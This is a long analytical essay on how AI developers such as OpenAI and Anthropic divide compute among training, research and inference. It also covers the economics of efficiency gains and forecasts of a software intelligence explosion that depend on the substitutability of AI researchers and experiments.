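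Anthropic got some of its additional hardware from a competitor, SpaceX, whose AI division develops the Grok models. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic capacity in the Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. All of this capacity is new to Anthropic, but any chips that previously trained or ran Grok are not new to the industry. Some of the chips were probably new to both, because SpaceX was also expanding its data centers quickly.

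### How a company divides its chips

An AI company uses its chips in four main ways. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training improves the model's behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Researchers run experiments to test methods before committing to a long training run. Inference produces the answers that customers see.

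Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure is one year's share of spending spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion for research. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

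By 2025, compute was split about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 total is inferred from its 2026 commitment of about $50 billion, which is roughly three times as large. Tom's Hardware estimated some of the Anthropic figures. The rest of Anthropic's compute went to free users.

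| Company and period | Compute spending | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9.0 billion | at least 66% | at most 27% |

OpenAI used a larger share of its compute to serve customers, while Anthropic used a larger share for research. Even so, OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's spending on serving customers more than doubled.

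Anthropic increased the share of its compute that went to research, although customers wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving them. If managers divided the hardware well, they must have valued one more chip for research at least as highly as the sales it could have produced. Outsiders can't check that judgement, since Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

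The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small share of research and training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024, a tenth of its spending on research and training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similarly low shares at two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before listing in Hong Kong, about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. They estimated the cost of each run from its number of operations, the chips' speed and typical utilization, and the rental price. The companies spent the rest on experiments, generating training data, and models they never released.

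These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation done are probably different, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost.

### Reinforcement learning and the smaller GPT-5

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, they learned to scale up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

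According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million and yields at least the same gain for 1% of the cost. The company would therefore gain by moving chips to post-training even if its budget didn't grow.

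Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In the example, the cost of the final run falls from $202 million to $22 million, a software gain of about ninefold. Epoch AI calls the tenfold estimate rough because the data are limited and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI seems to have used part of this gain to train with less compute. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

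Pre-training still improved models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used eight models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how performance rises with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as that relationship predicts. But developers could get better results for far less money from other stages of training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and would have considered this "a big disaster".

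OpenAI could have applied reasoning training to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which take longer on a large model, and good problems, which people must design and collect. Anthropic's lead in coding also gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, but Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, since OpenAI could have trained a small model on the outputs of a large one.

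All of this is inferred from outside the company. It is also unclear, as with distillation, whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training data.

### Reallocation or new hardware?

Training GPT-4.5 took up a large share of OpenAI's hardware, which the company could have moved to other work. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. It puts OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it was about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, so the run used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's hardware.

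OpenAI didn't repeat a training run the size of GPT-4.5's for GPT-5, which left more chips for other work. At a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges puts the cost of GPT-4.5 at about $400 million, or 8% of the year's spending on research and training compute. If GPT-5 cost less than that, its final run took under 5% of the $9 billion spent in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used a smaller share of its hardware for large final runs and a larger share for experiments.

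New hardware mattered much more, however. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Its spending on research and training compute rose by $4 billion, ten times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, so training a smaller model freed only a small share of its chips. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

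The growth of reinforcement learning also suggests that companies could supply hardware for it through reallocation only briefly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training, it would match pre-training in eight months. Continuing at that rate would require 1,000 times as much hardware each year. OpenAI's capacity grew only about fourfold, so the growth of reinforcement learning would have to slow soon after it became a large part of the budget. Epoch AI made this argument in September 2025 and did not expect the rapid growth to last much more than another year.

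For that reason, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A lack of good training text or suitable problems could prevent this. But if Epoch AI is right, the smaller run was a temporary result of finding a way to improve models with little compute, and training compute will resume its earlier growth once those gains run out.

Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute in 2024. As a rough estimate from the fixed-budget model, a tenfold gain in a use of that size raises total output by 17% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1. If σ is 2, output rises by 63% when chips can move between uses and 33% when they can't. But the model treats training and inference as separate products, and better training makes every chip that serves customers more valuable. The true benefit could therefore be larger, and some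 of the hardware that moves in response should go to inference rather than training.

### DeepSeek and the case for higher spending

In January 2025, investors had to consider how efficiency affects spending after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its cheaply trained V3. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value. Many commentators thought developers would need fewer chips if they could build good models with so little compute.

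Epoch AI considered DeepSeek V3's roughly tenfold compute saving a continuation of a long trend, with the compute needed for a given performance falling about threefold a year. A tenfold saving takes about two years at that rate, but V3 came only five months after Llama 3 405B, the Meta model it matched. Either DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend or Meta had not used the most efficient methods available.

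Epoch AI argued that such gains would raise spending. Whether people spend more on AI when it gets cheaper depends on how easily it replaces other goods and services, especially human labour. This is the Jevons condition applied to the whole economy, with AI as the improved use and everything else as the alternative. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is above 1, a larger share of income goes to AI as its price falls. Epoch AI doesn't think coal or oil can show what will happen with AI, because markets differ. For example, more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, but better fuel economy mostly hasn't made people buy more fuel.

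The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of American economic output rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the share declined because consumers had bought most of the devices they could use, as someone who owns a phone gets little benefit from a second one.

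Chatbots could reach the same limit once everybody has a good one. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid it by taking over more kinds of work. Wages make up about 60% of American income, while about 0.6% is spent on computing hardware, so AI that could replace any worker might justify a 100-fold increase in hardware spending even without economic growth. This is a forecast, and anyone who expects AI to stall near its present abilities should expect it to reach the limit.

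Epoch AI overstates the historical evidence. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, which refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending but doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase. Investment grew, chips got faster and new products appeared in the same years, and nobody knows how much companies would have spent if algorithms had not improved.

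Spending in 2026 still fits the prediction, and people who expected DeepSeek's efficiency to bring it down soon were wrong. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, and by May Epoch AI had annual AI capital spending approaching $1 trillion. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By the third quarter of 2026, it had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

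Some of this money pays for data center leases and power contracts that will provide capacity later. In June 2026, Epoch AI also found that capital spending at five of the largest companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations. This spending reflects what companies expect customers to want in future years, so it is only indirect evidence of how customers respond to lower prices now.

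### Wider access and higher performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of better algorithms. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as others reach the older ones.

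A company that only wants to match an existing model needs fewer chips after the software improves and can use the rest elsewhere, as the factoring teams did in 1996. A company that wants the best possible model gets more from a large training run than before, so it has a reason to make the run even larger. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main techniques to improve performance even at the largest scales. Distillation mostly helps companies match existing models, because it copies abilities that a larger model already has.

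*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But much of the progress in the best scores came from models that cost more to run, so customers who always want the best model may pay more even though last year's performance now costs far less.

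The price of a finished task is a better measure than the price of a token, because reasoning models produce many tokens before they answer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributed both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency. These are the seller's own figures, and they don't separate the software gain from the price cut.

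Revenue per dollar of compute is an even worse measure of software progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier and its compute and infrastructure costs were 300% higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore rose almost fourfold. More efficient software contributed to this rise, as did better models that customers would pay more for and demand that grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered.

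### Estimating the elasticity of demand

Anthropic's accounts show how easily a simple estimate of the elasticity of demand can go wrong. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. At the old prices, revenue would have been $17.6 billion, so usage grew by about 52% while average prices fell by about 3.4%. If the price cuts had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 12, which is implausible. Most of the new usage must have had other causes, such as better models and customers finding more uses for them.

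The division of hardware gives a different kind of estimate of σ. In the model from the first section, a software gain of k multiplies the ratio of the improved use's hardware to all other hardware by k^(σ−1). At OpenAI, the ratio of inference to research and training rose from 0.36 in 2024 to about 1 in 2025. If inference became 5 to 10 times as efficient and research didn't change, σ is between 1.4 and 1.6. At Anthropic, the ratio of paid inference to everything else fell from about 0.78 to 0.36 over a year, and the same calculation gives a σ of 0.5 to 0.7.

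One result is above 1 and the other is below it, so at least one must reflect something other than customers' response to lower prices. Anthropic's customers could not buy as much as they wanted, which kept inference small. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and that number doesn't depend only on the cost of an answer. Research also became more efficient, and both companies were investing in models they planned to sell later. The evidence for a σ above 1 is stronger for AI as a whole than for inference within one company, but neither is well established.

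Total spending can't show how much hardware was reallocated because it measures the size of a company's hardware budget, not how the company divides it. OpenAI could move every chip from pre-training to experiments without spending another dollar. Its capacity also grew about 17-fold in two years, enough to expand every use even as some lost share. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that most AI compute probably still goes to uses other than the leading developers' models, so those developers could keep growing by renting chips that now do other work. Their spending would also rise if manufacturers built new chips for them, so it can't distinguish reallocation across the industry from growth in the total supply of chips.

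## AI doing AI research: forecasts that hold hardware fixed

Unlike a faster factoring program, software that does AI research could help write its successor, because its output includes better AI software. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters now ask whether that could happen without new chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

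As soon as software could do AI research, its owners could move chips to it from other work. As the software improved, they would also have to keep deciding how to divide chips between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers design. Forecasters have written much more about the initial move than about the later division.

### The hardware overhang

Around 2010, many predictions of human-level AI relied on hardware trends. Forecasters expected computers as powerful as a human brain to become cheap, and programmers to work out the software within a few decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would follow if the software took longer.

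*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes their reasoning. If the software is easy to develop, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest computer they can afford can run it. They will have no spare machines for extra copies, so further growth has to wait for new hardware. If the software is hard to develop, computers will keep improving for years after they are powerful enough to run it, and whoever develops it can then run many copies at once or a few very fast ones. People who are pessimistic about software should therefore expect AI to arrive late but then advance very quickly.

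AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that, by the time the software exists, hardware might be able to run an AI much faster than a human thinks. The term has no agreed meaning, and the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises people to avoid it or define it each time they use it.

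Chess had an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer, so by the time programmers wrote it, ordinary computers were far more powerful than that level of play required. But chess programs improved gradually, and people gradually got more out of their hardware. A sudden jump requires the software to go from nearly useless to very useful quickly.

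Sandberg's reason for thinking that software might develop slowly also weakens the conclusion. He doubted that 10,000 people could achieve as much in one year as 1,000 could in ten, because some research steps must follow others. The same would be true of 10,000 copies of an AI, which would avoid part of the problem only if they also thought faster.

### How many minds the world's chips could run

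In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) estimated the size of the overhang. She put the world's computing capacity at 200 exaFLOPS (2 × 10²⁰ operations a second) or more. Published estimates of the human brain's capacity range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, all the computers in the world could run a few hundred extra minds. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* gives a range of 200 to 1,500 extra minds, or 50 million with the most favourable estimates. Grace compared the likely gain to the staff of one large company.

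The stock of hardware has since grown a great deal. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported over 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide in AI chips alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million, or roughly 25%, which implies a total nearer 20 million. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 20 million of them would equal about 40,000 minds at the median estimate for the brain. Google's chips would account for 10,000 of these.

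That is between 27 and 200 times the range AI Impacts gave in 2016. At the 25% annual growth that Grace assumed, capacity would have risen only about ninefold in ten years. The comparison overstates the new chips' advantage, because low-precision operations are easier than the ones in the older estimate. The uncertainty about how much computation a brain requires is also far larger than any change in hardware. The same chips could run more than a billion minds under the lowest estimate but less than one under the highest.

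Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses existing AI models to estimate that the hardware needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. If 70,000 H100s, roughly the number needed to train GPT-4.5, can run 300,000 copies, then 20 million H100s could run over 80 million copies. But each copy may not do as much work as a person. Eth and Davidson point out that early systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would equal only a few thousand experts.

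### A simple model of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson suppose that AI can do every task in AI software research and that the amount of hardware then stays the same. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which improve the software further. But improvements also become harder to find.

In their toy model, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. The same hardware then runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Even an infinite number of doublings would then take 8 months in total, although physical limits would stop the process long before it reached that many.

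Eth and Davidson describe the balance with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

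The estimates of r draw on research by Epoch AI that compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate is 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers.

These estimates probably make an explosion on fixed hardware look too likely. In all those fields, researchers got faster computers as their numbers grew, so counting only researchers attributes to them whatever the computers contributed. The problem is worse if software gains grow with the hardware used, as some gains in deep learning seem to.

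In this model, the owner reallocates chips only once, at the start, from training the AI to running it. The chips then have no other use, because the toy model doesn't include experiments or training. In reality, the owner also needs chips to train each improved version, and those chips can't run AI researchers at the same time. Eth and Davidson recognize that training a new generation could take months, but expect better algorithms to shorten that time.

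### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Thomas Houlden extended the analysis in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much research labour. With S for the level of software, L for research labour and C for the computing used in experiments, they write research input as

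R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

and the rate at which software improves as

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β).

The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which is Sandberg's point about 10,000 people. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and a, b and c are constants. Labour is proportional to S, because better software lets the same chips do more cognitive work, while C stays fixed, so each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden also set a ceiling on software and make the returns to research fall as software approaches it.

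They run the model many times, drawing these values from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Possible efficiency gain before the ceiling | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate from hardware and software together. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress at its recent rate.

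They say they have little confidence in the exact figures. The ceiling on software is largely guesswork, and the estimate of the immediate speed-up is based on a few surveys, some rough modelling and lists of possible improvements. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such an AI would speed up overall progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times.

The simulation holds fixed the amount of hardware that runs AI researchers and the amount used for experiments. This is consistent with its formula, in which the elasticity of substitution σ between labour and experiments is exactly 1, because at that value the best division of hardware stays the same however efficient the AI researchers become. If σ is actually higher or lower than 1, the owner should move chips from one use to the other as the AI researchers become more efficient, and the forecast is wrong about both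 the division and the pace of progress.

Davidson and Houlden also don't explain where the chips for the initial 900-fold increase in labour come from. Human researchers don't need chips to think, so replacing them with AI requires chips that were previously used for something else. The overhang argument centres on this reallocation, but Davidson and Houlden include it in their starting conditions.

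### The need for experiments

The main objection to these forecasts is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. How much this matters depends on σ. Progress can continue if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, any extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips.

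Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies respond to a 1% rise in wages relative to computing prices by using σ% more computing per researcher, the data give an estimate of σ.

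Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which would make research labour and computing good substitutes. But leading models became much larger, so an experiment at a useful scale needed far more computing in 2024 than in 2014. They therefore made a second estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research computing divided by the computing used for training. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with people. The second estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that experiments and labour are needed in fixed proportions.

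If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and if they did, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline estimate also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

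### Dividing chips between researchers and experiments

An example shows how these estimates differ. Suppose a company uses half of its research hardware to run AI researchers and half for experiments, and that this is the best division. New software then makes the AI researchers 10 times as efficient but leaves the experiments unchanged. The table applies the constant-elasticity formulas from the first section, with research output in place of total output.

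| Elasticity σ | Source of the value | New share for AI researchers | Research output, free hardware | Research output, frozen hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near-frontier experiments | 9% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.89 | different computing price | 44% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 50% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.49 | data from 2020 onwards | 75% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2.58 | baseline | 97% | 6.6 | 4.6 |

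If the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, the company moves nearly all of its experimental hardware to AI researchers, and research output rises 6.6-fold. If it is zero, the AI researchers now need only a tenth of their old hardware to think up the same number of experiments, so the company uses most of the freed chips to run more experiments. Output rises 1.8-fold, entirely because of this reallocation, since the additional ideas would otherwise go untested.

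The two cases diverge further as software keeps improving. If the AI researchers become 10 times as efficient again, output rises by another factor of 9.8 when σ is 2.58 but by only 9% when σ is zero. In that second case, further gains could at most double the original output, as AI researchers come to need almost no hardware and experiments get nearly all of it. Moving hardware hardly matters in the middle of the table, so Davidson and Houlden's fixed division would be a small error if σ is near 1.

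These figures are for research effort. Progress would rise by less if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

### Replies to the objection

Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. A company that can train a model of a given quality with a tenth of the computing can run ten times as many experiments on models of that quality. If experiments and AI researchers in the example both become 10 times as efficient, research output rises tenfold at every value of σ, and no hardware has to move.

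Eth and Davidson's reply depends on whether tests on models of a fixed size remain informative as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the company's main training run more effective by the same factor as its experiments. If a useful test has to be a certain fraction of the size of the best model, the number of useful tests therefore stays the same. The evidence from deep learning that some methods do better only on large machines favours Whitfill and Wu's objection.

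Automated researchers might also learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number x, which they hold constant. It is 1,000 if people can predict the result of a full-sized run from a test a thousandth of the size. If AI were better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests, x would rise, and the same hardware would yield the results of more near-frontier experiments. Davidson and Houlden cite similar possibilities from *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, such as smaller tests, better choices of what to test and fewer runs that fail because of bugs.

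In interviews for that forecast, AI researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power, their progress would be about 40% slower. If research needed experiments and labour in fixed proportions, it would be 90% slower, so the researchers evidently think they could adapt. But their answer was a guess about losing computing power, which is weak evidence about what would happen if a company added 900 times as much labour.

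Complementarity alone doesn't rule out a large acceleration. Forethought calculated that, for one elasticity of substitution below 1, a shortage of experiments would limit AI research to about 30 times its current pace.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies have begun to move chips in the way these forecasts describe. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Buying more chips can't explain a change in share, so this is reallocation in the strict sense, and one of the clearest examples on record. The computing also moved towards the use that had improved, as the model predicts when σ is above 1.

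Because the share grew 100-fold and can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI gave only the growth, so the share may still be small. The chips could have come from experiments or training, or from new purchases that would otherwise have gone to those uses. The agents had also become able to do work they couldn't do at all before, so the increase isn't a response to a measurable efficiency gain and can't be used to estimate σ.

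The chips' output is harder to determine. At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, consider the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret.

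Even if people truly became four times as productive, research output would rise by much less, because people are only one input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If σ is 1, quadrupling labour would then raise research output by about 60%.

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test whether AI progress is already sustaining itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. They also estimate that research effort and software efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually yields about the same percentage increase in efficiency. For AI progress to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain must therefore raise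 research productivity by a factor of 2.7, or about 15% per point.

They roughly estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point. At that rate, a 2.7-fold software gain raises research productivity only 1.8-fold, and the loop would slow down without more chips and people. They think the figure seems to be rising and can't rule out crossing the 15% threshold soon. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be off by more than the gap between 9% and 15%.

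AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If a system has two components that each use half of the computing, and AI improves one until it needs no computing at all, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part accounts for most of the computing. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new designs for neural networks.

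### Models that let hardware or tasks change

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also holds total computing constant but lets chips move between research tasks. The model divides the chips among the tasks AI can do to maximize total research output, and people do the remaining tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. When AI learns a new task, chips move to it from the tasks AI could already do.

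This shows why AI has to learn new tasks and become more efficient at the same time. Learning new tasks alone spreads the same chips over more work, while with efficiency gains alone, progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. By Tadepalli's formula, AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, no matter how many copies run. AI that can do 90% could raise it by up to about 370-fold.

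Tadepalli estimates that AI is learning new tasks fast enough to sustain an explosion. The estimated returns to efficiency are 1.07, just above the required value of 1, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of the software gain, k, would therefore improve the forecast more than better data on anything else in the model.

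Tadepalli's model uses chips only to run AI researchers. It leaves out experiments and training, and Tadepalli defers to future work the question of how a company would divide its computing among all three. The 49% probability therefore does not account for the main objection.

In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek instead let hardware grow. Their model is a network in which each technology can speed up progress in others, and higher economic output pays for more chips and data. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the model puts the strength of every link into a matrix, or table of numbers. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a change, is above 1.

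In an invented example with two technologies, software and chips, a 1% improvement in either raises its own rate of progress by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but the two together can, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A forecast that holds hardware fixed would miss this acceleration. However, the additional chips in this example have to be manufactured, which takes much longer than reassigning existing ones.

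### Who could move the chips

The world's hardware has many owners, though the overhang argument treats it as one pool. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies with the most advanced models often don't own the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

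Even Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can't use all of Google's chips, because Google rents many to other firms or needs them for other services, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in December 2025, a third of what Google owned. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers together used about 6.1 million, or around 30% of the world's stock.

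These figures show the limit on how much a company could gain by moving hardware. About half of OpenAI's computing served customers in 2025, so moving that half to research would have doubled the research hardware. OpenAI's capacity was growing about fourfold a year, so new chips would have given it the same increase in six months. Google could have roughly tripled DeepMind's computing by giving it all of the company's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing also tripled in 2025, so even this would have equaled about one year of the industry's growth.

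AI researchers could gain much more hardware than that from within the research budget, as OpenAI's 100-fold shift shows. A use that starts with 1% of the budget can grow 100-fold without taking any chips from customers or other companies. But the chips would come from experiments and training, so whether this helps depends on σ.

Epoch AI converts different chips to H100 equivalents by their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which ignores their other strengths and weaknesses. Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents come from its own TPUs, and programs written for Nvidia's chips have to be adapted to run on TPUs. Anthropic needed years to build software that can use several kinds of chip.

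Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. An H100 has 80 GB, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 of them to run. Many of the computers in Grace's estimate were phones and laptops, which could not run such a model. The chips that already run models for customers are the easiest to convert, because they hold a suitable model and can run it as an AI researcher in the same way they run it for a customer.

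Taking those chips away from customers would also be expensive, because Anthropic earns several times what it spends on serving customers, and that revenue helps pay for the next chips. Rental contracts slow the movement of chips between companies, though sometimes only briefly. SpaceX, for example, could give 90 days' notice and take back the chips it rents to Anthropic. It would have a strong reason to do so if its own AI researchers could produce more value with the chips than it earns in rent.
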